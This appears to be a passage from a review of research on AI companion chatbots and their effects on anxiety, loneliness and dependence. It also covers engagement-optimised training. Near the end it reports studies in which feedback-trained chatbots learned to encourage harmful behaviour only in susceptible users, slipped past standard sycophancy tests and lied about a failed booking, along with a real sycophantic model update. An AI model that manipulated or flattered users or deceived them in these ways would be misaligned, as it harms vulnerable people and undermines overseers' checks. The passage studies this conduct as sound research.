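Both accounts also predict trouble from a companion that answers only some of the time. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that inconsistent responses from attachment figures can make people anxious about the relationship and lead them to seek more reassurance. Learning theorists would expect unpredictable relief to produce a habit that is hard to break. If the companion always answers, attachment theorists would expect its users to relax and ask less often, while the clinicians would expect the habit to grow.

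### Experiments on loneliness

The best evidence of relief comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who measured loneliness rather than anxiety. In their first experiment on loneliness, they recruited 601 people online and assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways. Some talked to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-3, an early language model, and instructed to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Everyone rated their current loneliness before and after on a short form of the UCLA scale, scored out of 100.

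| How people spent 15 minutes | Number analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Researchers often express such changes as *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The drop was 0.25 for people who knew they were talking to a chatbot and 0.24 for those who talked to a person. The change with YouTube was smaller and not statistically significant.

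The chatbot did about as well as a person, but that person was a stranger from the same recruitment site, typing in a chat window, and the researchers did not compare the chatbot with a friend. About half the people recruited failed a confusingly worded check on the instructions. The main analysis excluded them, but including them gave similar results.

A later experiment gives better evidence of which part of a companion's behaviour brings relief. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4, a newer model. One was a warm companion, another was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the third chatbot. People rated how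 heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot.

All three chatbots were available for the same 15 minutes and answered quickly, so speed and availability can't explain why the companion did better, but its warmth probably can. If so, a companion might still leave the user less lonely if it kindly declined to answer the same worry a third time. The experiment did not test a warm chatbot that refuses requests, because the only one that refused them was also told to be emotionless.

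People who fill in the same loneliness questionnaire before and after chatting to a friendly bot may guess what the researchers hope to find. To reduce this problem, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited chatbot, a *d* of 0.40. A short conversation with a warm chatbot therefore seems to make many people feel less lonely for a while.

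It is harder to say how long the relief lasts. In a week-long experiment, 314 people had a 15-minute conversation with a companion every day, while 362 people in a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. Over the week, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it (*d* = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and similar on each of the other six.

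Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, including the control group, which never talked to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues give the control group's averages for three days, which were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1. The chatbot users averaged 36.6 before they talked, so they seem to have started their conversations about as lonely as people who had no companion. Each conversation reduced loneliness, but there is no sign that the effect carried over to the next day.

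De Freitas (2026) similarly reads the result as acute rather than durable relief. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor, praised the research to Schoenberger as the first rigorous causal evidence of its kind, though the evidence he described was for "momentary relief from loneliness". The pattern resembles the short-lived relief that Stark and colleagues found in cancer patients. Such relief isn't worthless, and the need to repeat it doesn't show that using a companion causes loneliness.

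### Evidence on anxiety

Few studies on this side of the debate measured anxiety. One exception is *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 176 South Korean students to talk to Luda Lee, a commercial companion chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student, at least three times a week for four weeks. None of the students had used it before, and there was no control group.

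| Outcome | At the start | After four weeks | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety (Liebowitz scale) | 25.3 | 23.2 | Yes |
| Loneliness (UCLA scale) | 28.0 | 26.4 | Yes |
| General anxiety (GAD-7) | 3.2 | 3.2 | No |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 4.5 | 4.7 | No |

Social anxiety, the fear of situations such as meeting strangers or speaking in front of others, fell by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and so did loneliness. Both changes are small. Students' negative feelings became less intense, but so did their positive ones, which is hard to explain as a simple improvement.

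The study had no control group, so the improvement in social anxiety could easily have had another cause. It ran in September and October, soon after the Korean autumn term begins, when students are getting used to new classes and people. The participants also started out somewhat more socially anxious than is typical for Korean students, and unusually high scores tend to fall back towards the average.

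The GAD-7 result is of limited use because the students had very little general anxiety to begin with. They averaged 3.2 out of 21 at the start, below the threshold for even mild symptoms. Kim and colleagues also excluded people who showed signs of severe mental illness. We therefore can't tell from their study whether a companion would help or harm someone with an anxiety disorder.

The finding on social anxiety also conflicts with *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times. Students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be more anxious about social interaction at the next survey, although those who felt more supported at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third. Neither study shows what caused the changes, so the effect of companions on social anxiety is still unclear.

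The largest reported improvement in anxiety comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults either to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder, symptoms fell by about 0.8 standard deviations more in the Therabot group than in the waiting group, which is a large effect. The difference was still there four weeks after the main treatment period ended.

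Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look better, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Still, the trial was randomised and measured symptoms of an anxiety disorder over weeks, and users could write to Therabot at any hour. A chatbot that is always available therefore doesn't necessarily make anxious people worse.

The trial is also weak evidence that companions relieve anxiety disorders. Therabot's developers trained it on conversations they wrote to follow established psychological treatments, mainly CBT. These treatments give people ways to examine a frightening thought and face what they avoid, so a good answer to the woman's third question might be to ask what she would do if she left it until morning. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, and participants knew they had joined a treatment trial. None of this may be true of a companion.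 It is meant to be good company, and a user can talk to it every night without ever working on the problem.

### Whether a companion can be a secure base

A companion is good at some of what an attachment figure does. It is more reliably available than any person, and the experiments on loneliness show that it can comfort people. De Freitas (2026) argues that users treat companions as attachment figures in other ways too. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

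Even this availability has exceptions, because companies change their chatbots without asking users. De Freitas describes how Replika users grieved after the company removed erotic role-play, many of them writing as though they had lost a partner. Such a sudden change might make a previously secure user anxious about the relationship.

A secure base should also help people go out and do things without it, but the evidence that companions do this is much thinner. De Freitas calls this the most tentative part of his case. He cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion felt more connected to their university than students who got no intervention. He also cites a survey of American teenagers in which 18% said they used companions to practise social interactions. Practice could well help a shy person, but the survey did not establish whether the teenagers then talked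 to anyone.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria, with 167 and 350 university students. Students who imagined talking to an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological wellbeing but less interest in seeing people in person than those who imagined a robotic one. The headline greatly overstates this result, because the students were reacting to a scenario and no actual friendship suffered. But if a warm chatbot naturally encouraged people to explore, one would expect the students who imagined it to be more interested in seeing people.

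A good partner also draws on knowledge of the person's life. The woman's husband might have met her manager, or remember that she had the same fear last spring and was promoted in June. Her companion could draw on last spring only if she had told it what happened, and it couldn't see that she had been sleeping badly for a week. In attachment terms, it responds promptly but may lack the information to respond appropriately.

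The last difference is that partners have limits, which the clinicians regard as helpful. An attachment researcher could reply that children don't become secure because their parents are tired, and that a sensitive parent with endless energy would be even better. That seems right but incomplete, because a sensitive parent can also tell when a child no longer needs help, and steps back. Feeney's hypothesis was about accepting dependence *when needed*, and a companion that treats every request as a need leaves that judgement entirely to the user. *The Dependency Paradox* quotes Bowlby, who thought that a healthy person must be able to rely on others but also "to know on whom it is appropriate to rely".

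### Why short-term relief cannot settle the dispute

Supporters and critics of companion chatbots both expect an anxious user to feel calmer five minutes after an answer. Supporters think the chatbot is acting as a safe haven, while critics think the relief is a reward that will make the user ask again. An experiment that measures people before and after a single conversation can't distinguish between these explanations, however large the study or the improvement.

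The two accounts differ about what happens between conversations. If the companion is a secure base, the woman should gradually ask less often, cope better on nights when the app is down, and perhaps raise the email with her manager. If it is reinforcing her anxiety, she should come back sooner each time and find an unanswered question harder to bear.

The week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because it measured loneliness before and after each conversation. Loneliness before conversations neither rose nor fell noticeably faster than in the control group, which gives no clear support to either side. The study also required everyone to have exactly one 15-minute conversation a day. Participants could not have a second conversation or skip a day when they felt fine, so the experiment could not have detected growing dependence or independence.

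The answer may also depend on whether people want support or reassurance, in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's terms. Most participants in these experiments probably wanted company, if they wanted anything from the chatbot. A lonely person who chats for 15 minutes has had some company and can enjoy it without being certain of anything. The woman, however, wanted to know that she would keep her job, which no companion could tell her.

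## The case that distress comes first, and what surveys and long-term studies show

In many surveys, people who rely on chatbots for company or comfort are lonelier or more anxious than people who don't. The chatbots may be responsible, but unhappy people also have more reason to use them, just as people who get a lot of headaches take more painkillers. If distress comes first, surveys would show this pattern even if the chatbots were harmless or helped a little.

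The argument that distress comes first is older than chatbots. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) draw on two theories. Self-medication theory holds that anxious or depressed people take drugs to relieve their feelings and may then become addicted. The other theory is similar but concerns people who go online to escape their problems. Chatbots may suit socially anxious people particularly well. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026) point out in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* that a chatbot lets users set the pace and doesn't expose them to another person's judgement.

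The view that distress comes first overlaps with the clinicians' view. The woman was worried about her job before she opened the app, and the reassurance cycle always starts with someone who is already anxious, so clinicians would also expect anxious people to use companions more. The two sides disagree about whether using the companion leaves her more anxious a month later than she would otherwise have been, and evidence that anxious people seek out chatbots can't settle that.

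### Why a single survey cannot show the direction

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 160 of whom use a companion chatbot. A researcher surveys everyone once and gets these results.

| | Anxious | Not anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a companion | 80 | 80 |
| Does not use one | 120 | 720 |

Half the users are anxious, compared with one in seven non-users. Perhaps 200 people in the town were already anxious, and 40% of them took up a companion, compared with 10% of everyone else. In that case the companions haven't changed anyone's anxiety, and there would still be 200 anxious people without them.

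Companions might instead cause anxiety. Suppose one in seven people was anxious to begin with, 160 people took up a companion for reasons unrelated to anxiety, and using it raised the anxious share of that group to half. Without companions, the town would have about 143 anxious people. The table would be the same under either explanation, so even surveying a million people wouldn't show which is right.

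A survey like this can also hide a benefit. If 100 of the 160 users had been anxious when they started and the companion had helped 20 of them recover, the users would still look much worse off than their neighbours.

### What one-off surveys have found

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, but did not measure anxiety.

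People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower on well-being, after the researchers adjusted for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. By comparison, single people scored 0.47 lower than people in relationships in the same analysis. Well-being was also lower among people who described their favourite character as a friend or partner, and among those whose donated chats more often involved companionship.

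In the survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on average. Heavier use and sharing more personal information were linked to a larger shortfall in well-being only among people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Neither link was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of the relationship.

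Some of this evidence fits the view that distress comes first. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, although the difference was only about three percentage points for each standard deviation in the size of their circle. The shortfall in well-being was 0.22 when Zhang and colleagues allowed for the size of that circle, compared with 0.48 when they allowed for intensity of use. The two analyses aren't strictly comparable, but part of the original gap probably reflects having few people to confide in. Three of the six well-being questions are also about loneliness, support and belonging, so someone with few friends would tend to score low whatever the chatbot did.

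In some donated chats, users described distress that clearly began before they used Character.AI. They wrote about mental health problems going back to childhood trauma, and one recalled being called "bad" by foster parents. Character.AI can't have caused these experiences, though it could have made their effects worse. The study also doesn't support the hope that companion chatbots can replace friends, because people with small social circles had lower well-being whether or not they used chatbots for companionship.

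Zhang and colleagues accept that lower well-being may have come first. Stanford HAI's article about the research, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is less careful. It quotes Diyi Yang, whose laboratory did the research, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A survey that compares different people at one moment can't show that any of them became lonelier.

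One-off surveys that measured anxiety give mixed results. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, medical students who depended more on AI tended to be more anxious, with a correlation of 0.34, meaning the two scores shared about 11% of their variation. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 students in Paraguay. Those who screened positive for anxiety on the GAD-7 scored slightly higher for chatbot dependence, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds and studies.

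The results for social anxiety are more consistent with people using chatbots to make up for something missing. Among 395 Chinese adults, Shen and colleagues found that more socially anxious people depended more on chatbots, and that the link was weaker among those who felt well supported by the people close to them. One would expect this pattern if people turn to a chatbot partly because they have nobody else to ask. However, support made only a modest difference.

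Insecurity in close relationships may also matter. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 AI companion users to test whether loneliness predicts how intimate people feel with their companion, and whether the strength of that link depends on age and relationship insecurity. They measured intimacy rather than anxiety or dependence, and a lonely person who feels close to a companion isn't necessarily worse off for it.

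Why people use a chatbot may matter more than whether they use one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of young adults in which those who used generative AI for social and emotional support were more anxious and depressed, while those who used it for learning and exploration were less so. Chatbots respond to both kinds of request at any hour, so availability alone can't explain the difference. Anxious people may ask chatbots for different things, or emotional support from a chatbot may do harm that help with homework doesn't.

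OpenAI had access to far more conversations than any university. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that the company's researchers used automated classifiers to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states in about 3 million voice conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations came from 6,000 heavy users over three months. The researchers also surveyed about 4,000 users. But signs of loneliness in a conversation may show only that lonely people talk to ChatGPT.

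The same problem affects a widely repeated result from the 28-day trial that accompanied this analysis, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Heavy users reported more loneliness and dependence, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Lonelier participants may have chosen to talk for longer, so on this point the trial is no better than a survey.

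### How repeated surveys try to separate cause from effect

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people twice and seeing what changes. The usual method is a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form consists of two equations:

- later anxiety = *a* × earlier anxiety + *b* × earlier use
- later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier anxiety

The terms *a* and *c* account for how anxious people tend to stay anxious and heavy users tend to keep using. If *b* is above zero, people who used chatbots more at the first survey were more anxious at the second than their earlier anxiety would predict. If *d* is above zero, anxious people went on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. Researchers usually report these numbers in standard deviations. A *b* of 0.10 would mean that people whose use was one standard deviation higher at the first survey were a tenth of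 a standard deviation more anxious than expected at the second.

This is better than a single survey, but it can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the woman's employer announces in January that it will cut jobs in June. She starts asking her companion about it straight away, while her anxiety builds slowly as June approaches. Because her use came first, it would appear in the model as a cause of her anxiety, even though the job cuts caused both.

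If a questionnaire measures earlier anxiety only roughly, the statistical model can't fully adjust for it, and some of the lasting difference between anxious and calm people will look like an effect of chatbot use. The simplest models also don't distinguish whether heavy users are more anxious than other people from whether a person becomes more anxious after using a chatbot more than usual. Only the second question matters here, and researchers need at least three surveys of the same people to separate the two.

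The gap between surveys also matters because the reassurance cycle is supposed to operate over hours and days. If the woman asks for reassurance every night for three weeks in March and then stops, surveys in January and July could miss the whole episode.

### Repeated surveys of anxiety

In the largest relevant study, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, about half a year apart. They measured anxiety with the GAD-7 and dependence with five questions adapted from smartphone addiction scales.

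Adolescents who were one standard deviation more anxious at the first survey scored 0.078 standard deviations higher for AI dependence at the second, after controlling for earlier dependence. For depression, the figure was 0.104. Those who were one standard deviation more dependent at the first survey scored only 0.018 standard deviations higher for anxiety at the second, which was not statistically significant. The figure for depression was also 0.018. By the standards Huang and colleagues use for cross-lagged effects, 0.078 is medium-sized, but it is small in everyday terms.

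They also asked why the adolescents used AI. Anxious adolescents became slightly more likely to use it to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and those who used it for these reasons became more dependent. Using AI for fun or for information did not predict dependence. This fits the idea that people become dependent when they use AI to cope, but these motives explain very little of the link between anxiety and dependence. The effect of anxiety on dependence was 0.009 through escape and 0.006 through avoiding being alone.

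Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now, but their data don't support that conclusion for companion chatbots. Their questions covered AI of every kind, including service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. They say they ran the surveys in the spring and autumn terms of 2022, but the definition of AI they quote from the questionnaire mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't release until the end of that November. Whatever explains this discrepancy, few of the adolescents can have had a modern companion chatbot when the study began.

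The finding that dependence had no effect on anxiety is also less certain than it sounds, because the reported figures suggest that a true effect of up to about 0.045 would still fit the data. That would be smaller than the effect of anxiety on dependence, but it could matter if it built up over several years. One of the five dependence questions asks whether people feel "anxious and upset" when they can't use AI. Anxious adolescents may agree with this partly because they are anxious about many things, which would exaggerate the link between the anxiety and dependence scores.

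A more recent study also found no sign that dependence leads to anxiety. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, measured AI dependence among 1,451 Chinese students in January 2026 and their anxiety in June, again with the GAD-7. The direct link was −0.030, indistinguishable from zero. Students who depended more on AI in January were slightly less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings in March, and students who avoided these less were less anxious in June.

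That result is also hard to explain if distress comes first. Anxiety tends to last, so if anxious students were already relying more on AI in January, those same students should have been more anxious in June. The researchers did not measure anxiety in January, so they can't say whether anyone's anxiety changed. They also asked mainly about AI for academic work, where dependence may reflect ambition as much as insecurity.

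Social anxiety could follow a different pattern from the general anxiety that the GAD-7 measures. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that continuous, undemanding support from a chatbot may be associated with more discomfort around people, which may in turn predict loneliness. But students who were already becoming more anxious around people might come to value a chatbot's support more, so even a link between one survey and the next would not show which came first.

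### Repeated surveys of loneliness

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) offers better evidence on loneliness because it measured social use of chatbots specifically and surveyed people four times over 12 months. The study included 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

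Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, they found effects in both directions. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again tended to use chatbots more later, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

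Chatbots may leave people feeling isolated without changing how connected they are overall. Someone could keep the same friends and still feel more cut off after months of using a companion chatbot, and a broad, stable measure of connection might change too slowly to show this. Alternatively, the single question may be noisy, in which case the model could not fully adjust for how lonely people already were. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution, which seems right, especially as fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys.

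The researchers also tested an alternative explanation, that a major life event such as a breakup might both make someone lonely and lead them to use a chatbot. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more, and neither did people who had experienced other major life events. Slower or less visible changes, such as drifting apart from a close friend, could still explain the result.

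### Case reports and psychiatric records

Some of the most alarming evidence comes from clinicians' case reports and from psychiatric records, which researchers in Denmark have searched for signs that chatbots harmed patients. Much of it concerns delusions rather than anxiety or loneliness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how harm might occur but can't establish that a chatbot caused or worsened a psychosis.

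Clinicians usually record a patient's chatbot use only if the patient mentions it and it seems relevant, so harmless use mostly goes unrecorded. Many patients may also keep their chatbot use to themselves, which would hide some of the harm. Some recorded cases may be coincidences, so counting them doesn't give a reliable minimum. It doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many patients used chatbots without trouble.

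Timing is also hard to judge. People who are becoming seriously unwell often sleep badly and withdraw from others, and both make long night-time conversations with a chatbot more likely. A sharp rise in use noted before a patient's admission could therefore be a cause of the illness or an early symptom of it. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, also say that media reports and lawsuits about individual cases are neither representative nor proof of cause. Such cases are still worth collecting, because even a survey of 2,000 people could easily miss a rare but severe harm.

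### The dispute over "addiction" and "attachment"

People who think distress comes first often add that researchers are too quick to call chatbot use an addiction. The word implies that the product controls the user, and makes it easy to forget why the user wanted it.

Some researchers defend the word "addiction". *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), an article from the University of British Columbia, describes research suggesting that some users develop addictive patterns that affect their daily lives. Karen Shen and her colleagues at the university suspect that chatbots encourage this by granting almost any request instantly and with little effort. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also argue for treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, though their paper is a viewpoint, not a study of patients.

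There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out. Researchers have mostly borrowed criteria for addiction to gambling, gaming or smartphones, such as needing more and more of something, feeling distress without it, and letting it crowd out the rest of life.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, argues that the research mixes up reliance, attachment and dependence. Relying on a chatbot means handing it a task or a judgement, while being attached to it means feeling close to it. Yan would reserve "dependence" for people who have lost control of their use or been harmed by it. Someone could talk to a companion every evening and miss it on holiday without meeting that standard. Yan also cites critics who warn against treating new or intensive habits as illnesses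 before anyone has shown that they impair people's lives.

Of the 22 studies of users that Yan reviewed, none offered strong evidence about cause and effect, and 16 offered only weak evidence. Yan chose and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might have reached different counts. But the surveys themselves give good reason to share Yan's concern about definitions.

Huang and colleagues reported that 17% of adolescents were dependent on AI at the first survey and 24% at the second. They classed adolescents as dependent if their average answer to five statements was above 2 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). An adolescent who chose 2 for four statements and 3 for the fifth would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The rise between surveys may be real, but the percentages are a poor measure of how many adolescents had a problem.

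Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used companions. They first called their outcome "pathological emotional dependency", then renamed it "problematic emotional dependence" and stressed that it was not a diagnosis. The new name is better, but the six questions still combine trouble cutting down with feeling understood by the companion. People who felt that the companion met their needs for closeness, competence and control over their own choices scored higher for dependence. Some of that link may exist because people who feel understood score higher on both measures.

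"Attachment" is similarly hard to measure. In the Character.AI survey, 12% of people gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their favourite character. Some of these people were probably describing a role in a story. A researcher could use the same data to report that either an eighth or half of users had a companion.

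Attachment may sometimes be harmful. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The clinicians' argument also doesn't depend on addiction. The woman might use her companion for ten minutes a week and meet no criterion for addiction, yet still find it a little harder each month to leave a question unanswered.

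### Which direction the evidence favours

The repeated surveys suggest that anxiety comes before dependence on AI. Anxious adolescents became more dependent, and neither large study using the GAD-7 found that dependence made people more anxious. This evidence is weak because both studies dealt mostly with general or academic AI, and neither followed people closely enough to detect a nightly habit of seeking reassurance. There is too little evidence on social anxiety to favour either direction.

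Loneliness may be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. Lonely people do seem to turn to chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found with both of their measures. Their evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is weaker because it rests on one question. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) offers some support, describing a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. So even if distress comes first, it doesn't follow that companions are harmless to lonely people.

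The surveys suggest that anxiety, depression and a wish to escape help determine who becomes dependent. They can't show how much the chatbot adds, because nearly all of them compare one user with another. They may explain why an anxious user relies on a companion chatbot more than a calmer user does, but not whether both would rely on it less if it answered differently.

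## The case that the fault lies in designing for engagement

Some critics would change what companies reward but leave companions always available, whereas clinicians who worry about the reassurance cycle would make them less available. De Freitas, whose experiments found that companions relieve loneliness for a while, writes that the challenge is "not to prevent attachment, which can be beneficial". He would keep a companion's constant availability, validation and empathy, and remove the simulated distress and guilt appeals that make it hard to leave. On this view, the woman with the email could safely have a companion that answers at two in the morning if its makers hadn't designed it to keep her talking.

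### How engagement becomes a training signal

To train a chatbot for engagement, a company needs a score for each reply, and users' behaviour supplies one for free. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, explained its method early on. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe these steps:

1. The company logs conversations. Chai collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot.
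2. Software labels every reply. In the simplest version, a reply scores 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if the conversation ended there.
3. A second, smaller model learns from these labels to predict how likely a user is to continue after any given reply. Engineers call it a reward model.
4. Whenever a user writes, the chatbot drafts several replies, and the app sends the one with the highest predicted score. Chai normally used four drafts.

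A company can also retrain the chatbot itself so that it tends to write high-scoring replies in the first place.

Suppose the woman asks about her job for the third time, and the chatbot drafts four replies. The scores here are invented.

| Draft reply | Predicted chance that she writes again |
|---|---|
| "You've asked this twice tonight and nothing has changed. Try leaving it until morning." | 35% |
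| "One curt email very rarely costs anyone a job. Sleep well." | 45% |
| "You'll be fine. What exactly did the email say?" | 85% |
| "You still sound worried. Has your manager been cold with you before?" | 90% |

When the app always sends the last reply, that reply can give an anxious user something new to worry about. No one at the company has to intend this. A reply that helps the user put the phone down and go to sleep ends the conversation, so software designed for engagement counts it as a failure.

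### What Chai and Meta found

Chai compared several reward models over 30 days, giving each to a separate group of new users. The figures below are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
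| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back. A company that wants to keep its users for months therefore has some reason not to maximise the length of each chat. But for anxious users, frequent return visits may be more worrying than long chats, because in the survey by Milton and colleagues, feeling dependent was associated with frequent use but not with long sessions.

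Irvine and colleagues also deliberately delayed the chatbot's replies. A one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and a two-second delay by about 6%. A company that tunes its product for engagement will therefore tend to choose instant replies, which makes it harder to separate responsiveness from engagement optimisation.

These results are dated, because the chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model that is tiny by current standards. The paper still has an "X%" where one of the results should be, so its exact figures may be unreliable. Chai measured how long people chatted and whether they returned, but not whether they became more anxious, lonely or dependent.

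Meta has since given a much fuller account in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement "breadth", roughly how regularly people chat, and "depth", how much they chat when they do.

Meta relied less on raw behaviour than Chai did. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also tried to predict several user behaviours, such as sending a heart or a written complaint, but found these signals noisy. It used only two of the predictions, and only to select training examples: whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

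Meta tested each new version against the existing one for a week, assigning users at random to one or the other. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public raised engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The team had optimized the other version too heavily for the reward model, so its replies scored much better on that model but users chatted slightly less.

Nie and colleagues describe extensive safety checks, and the characters became much better at following their instructions. They also tracked "preachy" replies and unnecessary refusals and tried to reduce them. Both are annoying, but if a companion gently declined to answer the woman's question a third time, that reply might be counted as either. The published tests cover engagement, safety and instruction following, not anxiety, loneliness or dependence, and a week is too short to show whether anyone is becoming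 dependent.

### What models learn from users' approval

Engagement optimisation can also use ratings, which seem safer than time spent chatting because users give them deliberately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Other language models, not real people, played the users and rated the replies.

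In one scenario, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they felt drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence. The chatbot had ordinary safety training and at first almost always gave sensible advice. When every user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest preferred honest advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and continued to advise the others properly. It identified them from background information that described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit descriptions.

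Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed this, because the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful replies, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes had odd results. In a separate scenario, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed travel booking had gone through. After filtering, it stopped lying but tried to talk users out of making the trip.

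Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad advice, or that any commercial companion has learned to identify them. They also rewarded the model after only one or two exchanges, too soon for it to learn to build a habit in users. Still, their result is a reason not to rely on averages. If anxious users reliably give a thumbs-up to reassurance, a model could learn to reassure those users in particular, and a company that looked only at its typical user would see nothing wrong.

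A related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

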